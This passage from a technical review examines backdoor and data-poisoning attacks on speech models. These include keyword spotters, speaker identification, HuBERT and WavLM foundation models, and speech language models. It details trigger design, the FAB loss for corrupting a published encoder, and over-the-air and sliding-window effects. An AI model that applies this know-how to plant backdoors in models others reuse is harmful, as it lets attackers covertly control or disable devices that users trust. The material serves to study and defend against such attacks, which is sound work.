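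Random placement gives the 100 clips some variety. If all the words run from 0.3 to 0.7 seconds, about 56 triggers overlap the word at least partly, including 33 that lie completely inside it, and the other 44 fall before or after it. But because the labels are unchanged, the word is always "off", so no time shift can give the network an example of the trigger on top of "stop".

None of the keyword-spotting experiments described here tests this directly by training the same network on the same poisoned clips with and without the shifts, then measuring the success rate at each offset. The closest evidence comes from speaker identification. Fortier and colleagues put their clicks at random positions partly so that the attack wouldn't depend on how the victim cuts long recordings into training segments. Such cuts, like time shifts, move the click and the voice together. The backdoor still worked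 even though training also added background noise and simulated room echoes to the recordings. All their models used this treatment, so its effect on the backdoor is unknown.

*GhostWord* (Nafez, Kiani Feriz and colleagues, 2026), an attack on speech transcription, handles overlap differently. It places a noise of about 0.4 seconds over one word in each poisoned recording and replaces that word in the transcript. The noise's position varies between recordings, but it always overlaps a word. With 10% of the recordings poisoned, the model wrote the attacker's word in the right place 89.3% of the time on average. The attack tolerated moderate errors in aligning the noise with the word, but larger errors could make it less successful. An attacker in a room has no recording to align with and would have to play the noise while the person says the word.

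## A backdoored speech foundation model reused for keyword spotting

In the attacks described so far, the attacker knew which task the poisoned model would perform. *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers* (Yun, Ronen and Sharif, 2026) describes FAB, an attack that doesn't require this knowledge. FAB targets a speech foundation model, a large network trained on unlabelled recordings and published for others to build on. The attacker downloads a popular one, trains a backdoor into it and uploads the altered version. A developer may later turn that version into a keyword spotter, a transcription system or something else.

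The attacker can't make the finished product output "off", because they don't know whether it will have that label. When the trigger plays, FAB only stops the model from working properly.

### From HuBERT to a keyword spotter

Yun and colleagues attacked the base versions of two foundation models, HuBERT (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) and WavLM, which have about 95 million parameters each. In HuBERT, convolutional layers turn the waveform into one list of numbers, called a frame, for every 20 ms, so a one-second clip gives 49 frames. Twelve transformer layers then combine information from the whole recording.

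HuBERT learns without transcripts. K-means clustering sorts the audio frames into groups of similar sounds, and each frame's group number serves as its label. Hsu and colleagues then hide stretches of ten frames and train the network to predict the labels of the hidden frames from the surrounding audio.

Yun and colleagues built the keyword spotter with a recipe from *SUPERB* (Yang, Chi and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for general speech models. The recipe uses the first version of Speech Commands with the usual twelve labels. The developer leaves the foundation model unchanged, takes a weighted sum of the outputs of all its layers, averages the result over time and trains a single linear layer to turn this average into a score for each label. Yang and colleagues reached 96.30% accuracy with HuBERT, but only 8.63%, about the same as guessing, with plain filter energies in place of a foundation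 model.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models* (2024) explains that this kind of training changes only the layer weights and the small added model. It therefore can't erase a backdoor inside HuBERT. Training doesn't reveal the backdoor either, because the developer's clips don't contain the trigger.

A base HuBERT is about 3,500 times the size of the smaller earbud spotter that Warlewski and colleagues built, so the attack is a more direct concern for servers and larger devices than for a watch or an earbud.

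### Two goals in one loss

FAB has to ruin the model's output when the trigger is present and preserve it otherwise. The training minimises a sum with one part for each goal:

L = 1,000 · (1 − cos(h, v)) + L_clean

Here h is the output of the fourth transformer layer for a recording that contains the trigger, and v is a fixed list of ones. 1 − cos(h, v) is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, an output of (3, 1) would be about 0.11 away from v = (1, 1), and an output of (1, −1) would be 1 away.

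As the distance shrinks, the output for "left" with a siren becomes more like the output for "stop" with a siren. The later layers then have little information to tell the words apart. The ones in the target vector have no special meaning, and random target vectors worked nearly as well.

The second part, L_clean, is HuBERT's usual training loss on recordings without the trigger. Computing it requires the group labels from the original training, which the publisher may have kept private. Yun and colleagues recreated them by clustering the outputs of the unaltered model's last layer.

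They compared this with a method from text models, which trains the altered model to copy the original's outputs on clean input. They tested both on speech recognition using the standard measure, word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. The copying method gave an error rate of 59.4% with the trigger and 14.2% without it. FAB gave 98.4% with the trigger and 11.4% without it, and the latter matched the clean model's rate without the trigger.

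The attacker needs no access to HuBERT's original training data. Yun and colleagues used about 115 hours of other audiobook recordings and made one pass through them. Each batch had 32 clean recordings and a copy of each with the trigger added. The word error rate under attack fell to 81.6% with half the recordings and to 25.4% with a quarter.

The trigger was an ordinary siren, dog bark, flute or oboe sound that started at a random point in each recording. It lasted for a fixed share of the recording and was normally 10 dB quieter than the speech, or a tenth of its power. Unlike Shi and colleagues, Yun and colleagues did not adjust the trigger's waveform and changed only the model.

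### Keyword accuracy with the siren

| Model | Sound | Accuracy without the sound | Accuracy with the sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean HuBERT | Siren | 95.7% | 93.3% |
| Backdoored HuBERT | Siren | 94.3% | 28.0% |
| Backdoored HuBERT | Flute | 94.4% | 18.6% |
| Backdoored HuBERT | Oboe | 94.0% | 27.2% |
| Backdoored HuBERT | Bark | 95.6% | 25.1% |
| Backdoored WavLM | Siren | 93.9% | 25.0% |

In the first row, which is the control, the clean HuBERT lost only 2.4 percentage points with the siren. The siren therefore doesn't just drown out the word, and nearly all of the loss in the second row comes from the backdoor. A developer who tested the backdoored model on ordinary clips would see a loss of 1.4 points with the siren version and 0.1 with the bark version.

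The last column gives accuracy, not attack success rates. An accuracy of 28.0% means that the model labeled 72% of the clips incorrectly, regardless of which wrong label it chose. A conventional backdoor that turned every word into "off" would also leave very low accuracy, about 8% with twelve equally common labels, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two kinds of attack.

If the siren made the input to the final linear layer identical for all clips, that layer would give them all the same label. The developer's training, which happens after the attacker has released the model, determines which label that is. The device would seem unresponsive while the siren played if most of the wrong answers were "silence" or "unknown", but it would carry out commands that nobody gave if they were "stop" or "go".

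A quieter siren lowered accuracy less but was still effective. With the siren 20 dB below the speech, at a hundredth of the speech's power, accuracy was 47.4%. Planting the backdoor with an equally quiet siren gave the same accuracy.

The choice of layer mattered more. When Yun and colleagues distorted the last layer instead of the fourth, the keyword spotter still got 75.1% right with the siren playing, but speech recognition had a word error rate of 96.2%. This is probably because the speech recogniser used only the last layer, while the keyword spotter combined all the layers and could still rely on earlier ones.

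Distorting the output of the convolutional layers had almost no effect, with keyword accuracy at 94.4%. Each output there depends mainly on about 25 ms of audio, so a frame far from the siren contains almost no trace of it that the network could use to change that frame. This doesn't explain why the attack also failed at the third transformer layer (93.3%) but worked at the second (30.6%).

### Does the siren work at every offset?

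Yun and colleagues also started the trigger at a random point in each test recording, and they report one average per task. For keyword spotting, average accuracy was 28%, but accuracy could differ considerably between offsets. For example, the average would be 28% if the siren failed at about 23% of the offsets, leaving accuracy at 93%, and reduced accuracy to 8% at the rest.

Speaker identification gives a tighter limit. With the siren, the same backdoored HuBERT identified the right speaker in 0.7% of recordings, compared with 79.1% for the clean model. If the siren had no effect in even 5% of the recordings, accuracy should have been around 4%. In that task, at least, the trigger can't fail across a large part of the recording.

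Keyword clips may be harder to attack because they are short. The siren's length is proportional to the recording's, so a siren in a one-second clip is much shorter than one in the long audiobook passages where the model learned it. A short siren might be weaker at every offset or fail completely at some, and telling these apart would require separate results for each offset.

Random placement during training is probably not the only reason the siren works anywhere in the audio. HuBERT follows the architecture in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020), which uses a convolution over neighbouring frames to encode relative position and has no code for each frame's absolute position. The keyword spotter also averages over time, which makes the trigger's location matter less. The contribution of random placement is unknown because there is no comparison model trained with the siren at a fixed offset.

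### A trigger that can move but not change order

A dog barking outside could activate a backdoor that responds to barks. To reduce such accidents, Yun and colleagues trained another version of HuBERT on a beep followed by a bark. They tested it on speech recognition, with these word error rates:

| Sound | Backdoored model | Clean model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| Beep | 11.9% | 13.0% |
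| Bark | 14.9% | 18.6% |
| Bark, then beep | 12.5% | 13.8% |
| Beep, then bark | 81.9% | 14.2% |

The backdoor activated only when the two sounds came in the trained order. Reversing them left the error rate at 12.5%, slightly below the clean model's.

A trigger can therefore work at any position in the recording and still depend on the order of its sounds. If the beep starts at offset τ and the bark follows d seconds later, changing τ moves the whole trigger without changing d. A position-independent trigger works at any τ, but it may fail if d changes or the bark comes first.

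The same applies to a single sound that changes over time. A rising chirp played backwards is a falling chirp, and a model that recognises the rising chirp at any offset may well ignore the falling one. A steady tone sounds the same backwards. A test of position independence should move the trigger as a whole, because cutting it into pieces and spreading them out, as in Koffas's experiments with the split tone, also changes the trigger.

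HuBERT is well suited to detecting the order of the beep and the bark because its transformer layers can relate any frame to any other. A small convolutional network with global pooling might not be able to detect it. If each output before pooling covers 130 ms of audio and the pause between the two sounds is longer than that, no output depends on both sounds. The average of the outputs is then nearly the same in either order, so a bark followed by a beep would probably trigger the backdoor too.

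The two-part loss, as described, doesn't penalise the model for reacting to a bark alone or to the reversed pair, so the selectivity seems to have developed without counterexamples. It may develop less readily with other sounds, or in one-second clips, where the beep and the bark have to fit alongside a spoken word.

### Playing the siren in a room

Yun and colleagues tested FAB over the air only on speech recognition. They played 204 recordings from an iPad and recorded them with a laptop one metre away. In the more realistic set-up, one loudspeaker played the speech while another, on the opposite side of the microphone, played a one-second siren. The backdoored model's word error rate was 82.74% with the siren and 16.56% without it.

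The siren was about as loud as the speech here, which made it much more noticeable than in the digital tests. It also raised the clean model's error rate from 15.30% to 24.84%. The backdoor still caused most of the damage, but the sound alone accounted for a larger share than in the digital tests.

The one-second siren affected far more than the words it overlapped. Audiobook recordings usually last several seconds, so a disturbance limited to those words would have corrupted only a small part of each transcript. The fourth layer combines information from the whole recording, so training with this loss could make it distort frames long before or after the siren.

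These results make an over-the-air attack on a keyword spotter plausible, but they don't include a success rate for one. The model also received complete recordings in the test, rather than the short overlapping windows that a listening device processes.

### Random placement in other speech attacks

By 2025, researchers were using random placement for different goals. Fortier and colleagues attacked speaker identification with a single click, and also trained models with up to 50 different 220 ms clicks at random positions, each tied to a different speaker. For each click, they chose a separate group of 100 or 250 speakers and poisoned 20% of those speakers' recordings.

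| Target speakers | Average attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.49% | 92.14% |
| 5 | 83.72% | 92.08% |
| 10 | 72.29% | 91.96% |
| 20 | 75.40% | 91.56% |
| 50 | 65.98% | 91.05% |

Unlike the FAB figures, these are true attack success rates, because the attacker chose the answer. With 50 targets, the best click succeeded 93.20% of the time and the worst 50.33%. A click produced the speaker assigned to a different click in at most 0.35% of the tests.

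In a further test, Fortier and colleagues used the same click for 20 targets. It produced the intended speaker 5.08% of the time, about what chance would give, and one of the other 19 targets 94.71% of the time. The model responded to the click in 99.79% of cases, wherever it fell, but the click did not indicate which target the attacker wanted. This is strong evidence that a network can learn to respond to a short everyday sound at random positions. The lower rates with many different clicks probably reflect the difficulty of telling them apart from each other and from ordinary noise. All the clicks were added digitally, so how well they would work in a room is unknown.

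The same research group attacked speech language models, which connect a speech encoder to a text model, by inserting a typewriter click at random positions in the audio. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) found that one 220 ms click changed the model's answer about a speaker's emotion, age or gender, with success rates of about 94% in their main set-up. One click did not work for transcription, but when they repeated it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds, the model wrote the attacker's sentence 99.2% of the time. Replacing a transcript with an exact sentence is harder than making the transcript useless, which may be why FAB needed only one siren.

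In a recent attack, Nafez and colleagues align their noise trigger with a chosen word instead of placing it at random, to keep the noise off the neighbouring words. They use software to find the start and end of each word, then centre the noise within the chosen word if the word is longer than the noise.

To test whether an attacker's chosen answer survives when somebody reuses a poisoned encoder, the researchers kept the encoder in the speech language models fixed and trained the other parts on clean data. The click still produced the answer "angry" 63.5% of the time in emotion recognition, but the attack failed for transcription, age and gender. In those three tasks, the clean training made the connecting layers treat recordings with and without the click almost identically.

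FAB may avoid this problem because it removes information from the encoder's output instead of adding a trace of the click, which later layers could learn to ignore during clean training. Those layers can't learn to recover a word that the output no longer contains.

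## Triggers that fill the whole recording and so have no offset

A siren or a click starts at a particular moment, so a model has to learn it at every offset. Some researchers avoid this by changing the whole recording instead of adding a sound to it. An echo, a higher pitch or a different voice starts and stops with the speech. The one-second tone in the phone demonstration came close to having no offset, but somebody still had to switch it on.

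A trigger that changes the speech itself removes both timing unknowns. It always overlaps the speech, and it moves through the window with the word, and keyword spotters already tolerate some variation in the word's timing. The attack then depends on how the change gets into the sound. If software has to make the change before the microphone picks up the speech, an attacker can play a prepared recording but can't alter what somebody else says live.

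### The echo of a particular room

In TrojanRoom, an attack by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Devil in the Room*, the room makes the change. A voice reaches the microphone directly and then again as reflections from the walls and furniture. A reflection that travels 3.4 metres further arrives about 10 ms later. The room impulse response, h, lists how strongly the sound arrives after each delay. If x is the speech, the microphone receives

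y[m] = h[0]·x[m] + h[1]·x[m−1] + h[2]·x[m−2] + …

plus some noise. This operation is a convolution. Every sample of the speech produces the same pattern of echoes, so if the person starts to speak 300 ms later, y also comes 300 ms later and is otherwise the same. Unlike the formula for an added sound, this one contains no offset τ. Chen and colleagues point out that this solves the problem of synchronising the trigger with the speech, which Shi and colleagues had raised.

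The attacker poisons the training data and later enters the room and speaks, without carrying a loudspeaker. Because measuring the room with test sounds would look suspicious, the attacker notes the room's size, its wall materials and the position of the device, and estimates the reverberation time, which is how long a sound takes to fade by 60 decibels. A generative network uses this information to produce artificial room responses one second long, and the attacker convolves the poisoned clips with them.

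A backdoor that reacted to the echo alone would disrupt every command spoken in that room. Chen and colleagues therefore poison only clips of one word outside the spotter's vocabulary, and add the echoes of other, real rooms to the remaining clips. The model should then give the attacker's label only when somebody says that word in that room.

They tested three command models, a recurrent network with attention (Att-RNN) and two convolutional networks, in five rooms with reverberation times from 0.56 to 1.97 seconds. The default poisoning rate was 10%. The table gives averages in percent.

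| Network | Words | Accuracy of clean model | Accuracy of backdoored model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-CNN | 10 | 83.61 | 81.52 | 93.23 |
| Att-RNN | 10 | 91.50 | 88.85 | 94.50 |
| BC-ResNet | 10 | 92.96 | 90.47 | 92.85 |
| DS-CNN | 35 | 79.00 | 78.50 | 98.52 |
| Att-RNN | 35 | 85.89 | 83.67 | 95.07 |
| BC-ResNet | 35 | 93.05 | 91.23 | 93.50 |

These figures come from recorded commands played through a loudspeaker. When five volunteers spoke the commands themselves, 1.5 metres from the microphone, average success rates on the command models ranged from 43.39% to 95.05%. So the attack works with live speech and no equipment, but much less reliably for some combinations of speaker and model.

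The benefit to the attacker is also modest for a keyword spotter. Someone in the room could just say "off", and the backdoor lets them get the same result with a word that sounds harmless.

### A problem of place instead of time

TrojanRoom works whenever the attacker speaks, but its success rate varies with the attacker's position in the room. Chen and colleagues moved the loudspeaker to 41 positions in a room of 6.80 by 5.85 metres. With ten commands, the success rate was above 85% at nearly all of them, including some more than five metres from the microphone. The lowest rate was 63.4%, at a position close to the microphone, where the direct sound is strong and the echoes are relatively weak. In an earlier trial, they recorded trigger-free test clips in the same room as the triggered ones just by moving the loudspeaker to within 20 cm of the microphone. An earbud or a phone held to the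 mouth would probably pick up too little echo for this attack to work.

The attack also depends on which room the echo comes from. In a digital test with ten rooms, the attack on a ten-word model succeeded 89.0% to 97.5% of the time with the echo the model had learned. With the echo of a room of similar size and materials, the rate was 36.7% to 68.8%, and with that of a dissimilar room it was at most 42.5%. Rearranging all the furniture lowered the success rate sharply, while people walking around lowered it only slightly.

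A sliding window could also interfere with the trigger, although the formula has no offset. In training, each response acts on a separate clip with silence before it, but a live window also contains echoes of earlier speech. With a reverberation time of 0.8 seconds, a sound fades by only 15 decibels in 0.2 seconds, so a word spoken just before the window can leave a clear trace in it. The window may also end before the echoes of the poisoned word have developed. An attacker can let the earlier echoes fade by pausing before speaking, but can't control where the device ends the window.

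This is an inference from the way echoes work. Chen and colleagues report success per command, not for successive windows of a continuous stream.

### Pitch, voice and rhythm

Other designs change the speech with software. In *PBSM*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) raise the pitch of the whole clip by five semitones, which multiplies every frequency by about 1.33. They describe this change as independent of the time dimension. In a network with an LSTM layer, the pitch shift worked better than short sounds when they poisoned less than 1% of the clips, but in a purely convolutional network it worked less well.

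To get good results on both, they added a very short, loud pulse next to the loudest part of the word. *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, a later study of the same method, reports success rates on four networks of 73% to 86% with the raised pitch alone and 90% to 96% with the pulse added.

Unlike a trigger that fills the whole recording, the pulse has a position, which depends on the word rather than the clip. To place the pulse, software can easily find the loudest part of a finished recording, but someone using a loudspeaker would have to predict that moment while another person was talking.

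An attacker who speaks in a higher voice, instead of using software to raise the pitch, may not activate the backdoor. The software multiplies every frequency, which also raises the resonances of the mouth and throat. Those resonances stay roughly the same when a person raises their pitch. The experiments tested only pitch raised by software, so the effect of a naturally high voice is unknown.

*VSVC* (2022) uses a converted voice as the trigger. Voice conversion makes a recording sound as if a different person had spoken the same words. With 1% of the clips poisoned, the attack succeeded 92% to 99.6% of the time on ten words. The converted voice is present whenever there is speech, so the attacker doesn't have to choose where to put the trigger, but voice-conversion software has to convert each command before the device receives it.

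Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, change how long the word lasts. Their software finds the speech in a clip, then repeats or merges frames to stretch it to up to twice its length or shorten it to as little as half. A neural network turns the altered frames back into audio. The attack succeeded more than 99% of the time on Speech Commands with 150 to 300 poisoned clips.

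The stretched word can move within the window, but the model may need all of it to recognise the rhythm. A 0.4-second word fits in a one-second window at any offset from 0 to 0.6 seconds. Stretched to 0.8 seconds, it fits only at offsets from 0 to 0.2 seconds. A trigger that depends on duration could therefore be more sensitive to the window's position than the original word, though the experiment didn't test this.

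An attacker can play altered speech in a room if they prepare it in advance. In *Speed Master*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed the speed of 100 recordings without changing their pitch and played them through a loudspeaker in a conference room. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time on two speaker-identification models. This method helps an attacker impersonate someone, but it adds little against a keyword spotter, because the attacker could play an ordinary "off" instead of an altered "left". To make the spotter classify another person's live "left" as "off", the attacker would have to change that person's voice before it reached the microphone.

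### A filter that survived a time shift

*GDBACK* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a whole-recording trigger with a time shift, but on speaker identification rather than keyword spotting. The trigger runs each recording through ten identical all-pass filters in a row, which delay some frequencies more than others but leave the strength of every frequency unchanged. With the paper's settings, the total delay works out at about 12 ms around 4 kHz and about 0.1 ms at the lowest frequencies.

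The filter, like a room, changes every moment of the speech in the same way. When Xiong and colleagues shifted the test recordings by 80 ms, the attack succeeded 99.8% of the time, and 99.7% without the shift. The bird chirp trigger had failed when it was moved by only 50 ms.

However, the comparison favours the filter. The shift moved the speech and the trigger together, and 80 ms is a small part of a three-second segment. The model was again ECAPA-TDNN, which pools over time. The result supports the expectation that a filter can't be misaligned, but the test didn't include windows that start in the middle of a word.

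I expect the filter to work better on such windows than a room echo does. The filter's response lasts only a few tens of milliseconds, so sound from before the window affects just the first few frames, while the echo of a large room can affect the entire window.

Like the other software triggers, the filter has a practical limit, because speech straight from a person's mouth doesn't contain it. Xiong and colleagues filtered the recordings before playing them from a smartphone one metre from a computer. The success rates on three models were 96.5%, 99.0% and 78.0%.

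### When the speaker's own voice is the trigger

*You Are the Trigger* (Krčo, Dodd and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that activates when a particular person talks, so the attacker doesn't have to process the recording or time a sound. Everyone else gets normal results. The attacker needs some recordings of that person and control over the model's fine-tuning, but does nothing once the model is in use.

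The model first learns to tell speakers apart, then learns to produce the attacker's output for the chosen speaker. In the main test, speech recognisers were trained to output a fixed sentence whenever the speaker was the actor Judi Dench. Whisper-medium did so for 90.2% of new recordings of her voice, and Parakeet for 97.0%. Other speakers triggered the sentence in at most 1.7% of cases. For four other target speakers, Whisper-medium's average success rate was only 49.9% to 67.7%.

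Krčo and colleagues tested large speech recognisers and language models that accept audio, not keyword spotters. A one-second window contains much less evidence of who is talking than a longer recording, and a network with 30,000 parameters may have little capacity to learn to identify the speaker. The window could also contain only half a word. It is unknown whether the attack would work under these conditions.

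If the voice conversion in *VSVC* imitates a real speaker closely enough, that person's natural voice might also activate the backdoor without any software. Krčo and colleagues describe the earlier voice-conversion attacks as requiring the attacker to convert the speech at test time, so those results don't show whether a natural voice would work.

### Padding and the edge of the clip

A trigger applied to a recording as a whole can still have an offset. *Evil Operation* (2023) describes PaddingBack, an attack on speaker recognition that uses padding, a routine way to bring recordings to the same length. The attacker pads the last 600 samples (37.5 ms at 16 kHz) with either zeros or a copy of the recording's beginning. With 10% of the training recordings poisoned, both versions succeeded at least 98.8% of the time.

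In a one-second clip, this padding would always start at 0.9625 seconds, so it is a fixed-offset trigger, even though it is an ordinary edit rather than an added sound. *Evil Operation* tested it only on digital files and concludes that use over the air would need further training, including training to make the trigger work at any position.

The trigger may also work less reliably on audio files than the original results suggest. When Xiong and colleagues tested PaddingBack on three models and two datasets, its success rate ranged from 25.56% to 82.97%. They used half the original study's poisoning rate and left the length of the recordings unchanged, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

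A sliding window makes the problem worse, because a live stream has no end for the attacker to pad. The last 37.5 ms of each window contain whatever the microphone has just picked up. To imitate the zeros, an attacker would need perfect silence exactly at the end of a window, and a loudspeaker can't remove the background noise in a room. Even if the gap were silent enough, with a 100 ms hop it would be 100 ms before the end of the next window.

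The copied version does no better, because the next window has a new beginning that the copy doesn't match, and the copy is no longer at the end. These conclusions follow from how the padding works, not from a test on a live stream.

Silence at the edges of the clips could also have helped the rhythm trigger succeed. After stretching or squeezing the word, Yao and colleagues fill the rest of the clip with pure silence at both ends, which a microphone in a room would never record. The triggered test clips have the same silence, so a network could score well partly by recognising it rather than the rhythm. Adding the same silence to clips with normal rhythm, or filling the edges of the altered clips with room noise, would show how much of the success depends on the rhythm.

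## What continuous listening does to a trigger

A wake-word detector on a live stream classifies the same trigger many times as its window moves forward, and combines the results before it reacts. A trigger may therefore wake the device even if it works at only some offsets in a clip. Working at every offset doesn't guarantee this, because too few windows may contain the whole trigger.

### From a posterior to an activation

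*Normalise or condition?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a complete decision chain for a drone that obeys ten spoken commands, such as "up" and "stop". The drone has no wake word, but a wake-word detector goes through much the same steps.

Every 0.1 seconds (the hop), the drone's computer reads a new block of sound and classifies the latest 1 second of audio (the window), so consecutive windows share 0.9 seconds. For each window, the network outputs a posterior probability for every command.

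Single posteriors are noisy, so the software averages the most recent ones. If p_t is a word's posterior in window t and the average covers M windows, the smoothed posterior is

s_t = (p_t + p_{t−1} + … + p_{t−M+1}) / M

Lin and colleagues use M = 3. The drone acts on a command when the command's smoothed posterior exceeds 0.7 in two consecutive hops. It then ignores the same word for one second, which is called a lockout. Without a lockout, as López-Espejo and colleagues explain, a detector could count one spoken word twice, because several overlapping windows contain it. If the windows don't overlap, the detector could miss a word that falls across the boundary between two of them, because neither posterior may be high enough.

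Keyword spotters score audio in different ways. *Max-Pooling Loss Training of Long Short-Term Memory Networks for Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* (Sun, Raju and colleagues, 2017) describes an "Alexa" detector built at Amazon with a recurrent network that outputs a posterior every 10 ms. *Multilingual Query-by-Example Keyword Spotting with Metric Learning and Phoneme-to-Embedding Mapping* (Reuter, Rollwage and Meyer, 2023) compares each window with a few recordings of the wake word, so its score is a similarity rather than a posterior. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) does the same with the encoder of a large speech recogniser.

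| System | Audio behind each score | Condition for a detection | Pause before the next detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1 s, every 0.1 s | Mean of 3 posteriors above the threshold twice in a row | 1 s for the same word |
| Reuter and colleagues | 1 s, every 0.1 s | One score above the threshold | 1 s |
| Kim and colleagues | 1.5 s, every 0.1 s | One score above the threshold | At least 1 s, and the score must first fall below the threshold |
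| Sun and colleagues | Continuous, a score every 10 ms | Mean over 0.3 s above the threshold | 0.4 s |

Some detectors score parts of the wake phrase separately. *End-to-End Streaming Keyword Spotting* (Alvarez and Park, 2018) uses as its baseline an older Google system with outputs for the individual sounds of "Ok Google". That system averages each output over 100 frames and multiplies the averages, so a trigger that raised only one output would not activate it. Alvarez and Park trained their own network to produce a single score that peaks at the last sound of the phrase, so it needs no separate smoothing.

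Many products then check the result with a larger model. According to López-Espejo and colleagues, Apple runs a second, more accurate detector on the device, and a server may check the audio again with a full speech recogniser.

Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, traced this process in an Amazon Echo. Its local model gives each possible wake word a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above 0.57, the Echo turns on its light and starts sending audio to Amazon. The threshold drops to 0.43 while the device is playing music or handling a call. Amazon's server then checks the audio for the wake word and stops the upload if it finds none. This check takes one to two seconds, and the Echo uploads at least that much sound in the meantime, including about half a second from before the wake word.

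A server check, which the drone lacks, should limit what an attacker gains from a backdoor in the local model. If the trigger is a chirp, the uploaded audio contains no "Alexa", so the server would normally end the session before the device carried out any command. The device would still have uploaded a short piece of private sound.

### How many windows contain the whole trigger

Let W be the length of the window, h the hop and l the length of the trigger. A window contains the whole trigger if it starts before the trigger does and ends after it. The possible starting times cover a span of W − l, so about (W − l)/h windows contain the whole trigger. About (W + l)/h windows contain at least some of it, so about 2l/h contain only part of it. These counts can be off by one, depending on how the trigger lines up with the windows.

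This example uses W = 1 second, h = 0.1 seconds and invented posteriors. The model gives the wake word a posterior of 0.95 if the window contains the whole trigger and 0.02 otherwise. The detector averages the posteriors from ten windows and has a threshold of 0.8.

| Trigger length | Windows with any of the trigger | Windows with all of it | Highest smoothed posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 11 | 9 | 0.86 |
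| 0.5 s | 15 | 5 | 0.49 |
| 1 s | 20 | 0 | 0.02 |

For the shortest trigger, which lasts 0.1 seconds, the highest average of ten posteriors includes nine high values and one low one, which gives (9 × 0.95 + 0.02)/10 = 0.857. For the half-second trigger, it includes five of each, which gives 0.485. Only the 0.1-second trigger activates the device. In the *FlowMur* experiments on separate clips, however, longer triggers worked better.

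Less smoothing changes the result. Under the drone's rule, two high posteriors and one low one average only 0.64, so the trigger needs four high posteriors in a row. A half-second trigger produces five and would succeed, while a 0.7-second trigger produces three and would fail. If one window above the threshold is enough, as in the detector by Reuter and colleagues, triggers up to about 0.9 seconds long would work.

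Smoothing also delays the activation. With the ten-window average, the ninth high posterior arrives 0.8 to 0.9 seconds after the 0.1-second trigger ends. By then the trigger is near the start of the window, and the rest of the window contains whatever came after it. If somebody starts to speak during the delay and spoils just one of the nine posteriors, the peak average falls to 0.76, below the threshold.

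### When the window contains only part of the trigger

The 0.02 for truncated triggers is the least certain number in the illustration. Shi and colleagues and Lan and colleagues both draw their offsets only from 0 to n − l, so their poisoned clips never contain a truncated trigger. The network may well still produce a confident output for one, because models for isolated words tend to produce posteriors close to 0 or 1, according to López-Espejo and colleagues.

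Suppose the model responds whenever the window contains at least a fraction f of the trigger. The number of high posteriors is then about

(W + l − 2fl)/h

With f = 1, this equals the earlier count of complete triggers. With f = 0.5, it equals W/h, or ten windows, regardless of the trigger's length, so all three triggers in the table would reach a smoothed posterior of 0.95 and activate the device. Whether the longer triggers work therefore depends almost entirely on how the model responds to partial triggers, which training did not specify.

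A detector can't be so strict that it misses real wake words. A half-second wake word also fits completely into only five windows, so the detector in the illustration would miss it if it responded only to whole words. The owner would notice and shorten the average, lower the threshold or train the model on partial words. The first two changes would also help the trigger, but training on partial words would help it only if the model learned to respond to partial triggers as well.

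The owner's random time shifts can truncate some triggers by accident. If a data supplier had placed half-second triggers at random offsets in one-second clips, shifts of up to 100 ms would cut off part of the trigger about 10% of the time, and never more than a fifth of it. A network that learned to accept four fifths of the trigger would respond in seven windows, and the smoothed posterior would peak at 0.67, still below the threshold of 0.8.

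A steady tone will probably survive truncation better than a chirp or an optimised noise, because both of those change over time. A trigger made of a beep followed by a bark should be especially sensitive to truncation, because either sound alone rarely activated the backdoor in the HuBERT model.

Experimenters could measure this with existing models and test clips. They would use offsets from −l to n, instead of 0 to n − l, and report the success rate for each fraction of the trigger inside the clip.

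### Commands recorded after the wake word

A voice assistant handles the command differently from the wake word. Once it has detected the wake word, it records the request, and a recogniser processes the recording and returns one answer, without averaging posteriors over a moving window or applying a lockout. If somebody plays a trigger during the request, the recording usually contains all of it. Success rates on separate clips therefore predict a trigger's performance better for command recognisers than for wake-word detectors.

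The timing is also less uncertain, because the wake word and the device's light show roughly when the recording begins. They don't show it to within 50 ms, the offset that made the fixed bird chirp fail. An Echo uploads audio starting about half a second before the wake word, which adds to the offset. A request can also last several seconds, so the trigger has more possible positions than in a one-second clip.

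*GhostPrefix* (2026), which describes adversarial sounds against ordinary speech recognisers, notes that most such attacks assume the sound is aligned with the speech, and that this assumption fails for live audio. Its method puts a short sound before the speech so that the two don't overlap. This suits a recogniser that processes a whole request better than a wake-word detector, whose window may have moved past the sound before the word is complete.

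### Why success per clip says little about a stream

An attacker targeting a live detector cares about the share of played triggers that activate the device. The owner also cares about the number of false activations per hour when nobody is playing the trigger. Neither rate can be worked out from the attack success rate on clips alone.

Suppose that each time the 0.1-second trigger plays, it works in eight of the nine windows that contain all of it. Its success rate at random offsets in test clips would be about 89%. In the detector that averages ten windows, the smoothed posterior would never exceed 0.76, so the trigger would not activate the device. The trigger would always activate a detector that requires only one high score.

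Lin and colleagues measured a large gap between clips and streams for ordinary, unpoisoned models. They compared a plain feature table with a version that subtracts the estimated rotor noise:

| Measurement | Plain features | Noise subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on noisy clips | 81.2% | 83.2% |
| Noise-only clips mistaken for a word | 3.6% | 6.9% |
| False alarms per hour of continuous rotor noise | 0.8 | 7.7 |
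| Commands detected with one false alarm per hour allowed | 84.2% | 75.3% |

The last row is for speech as loud as the rotors. On clips, subtracting the noise seemed to help slightly, although it caused about twice as many false alarms. On the stream, it caused almost ten times as many, and once the threshold was high enough to suppress them, the drone missed more commands.

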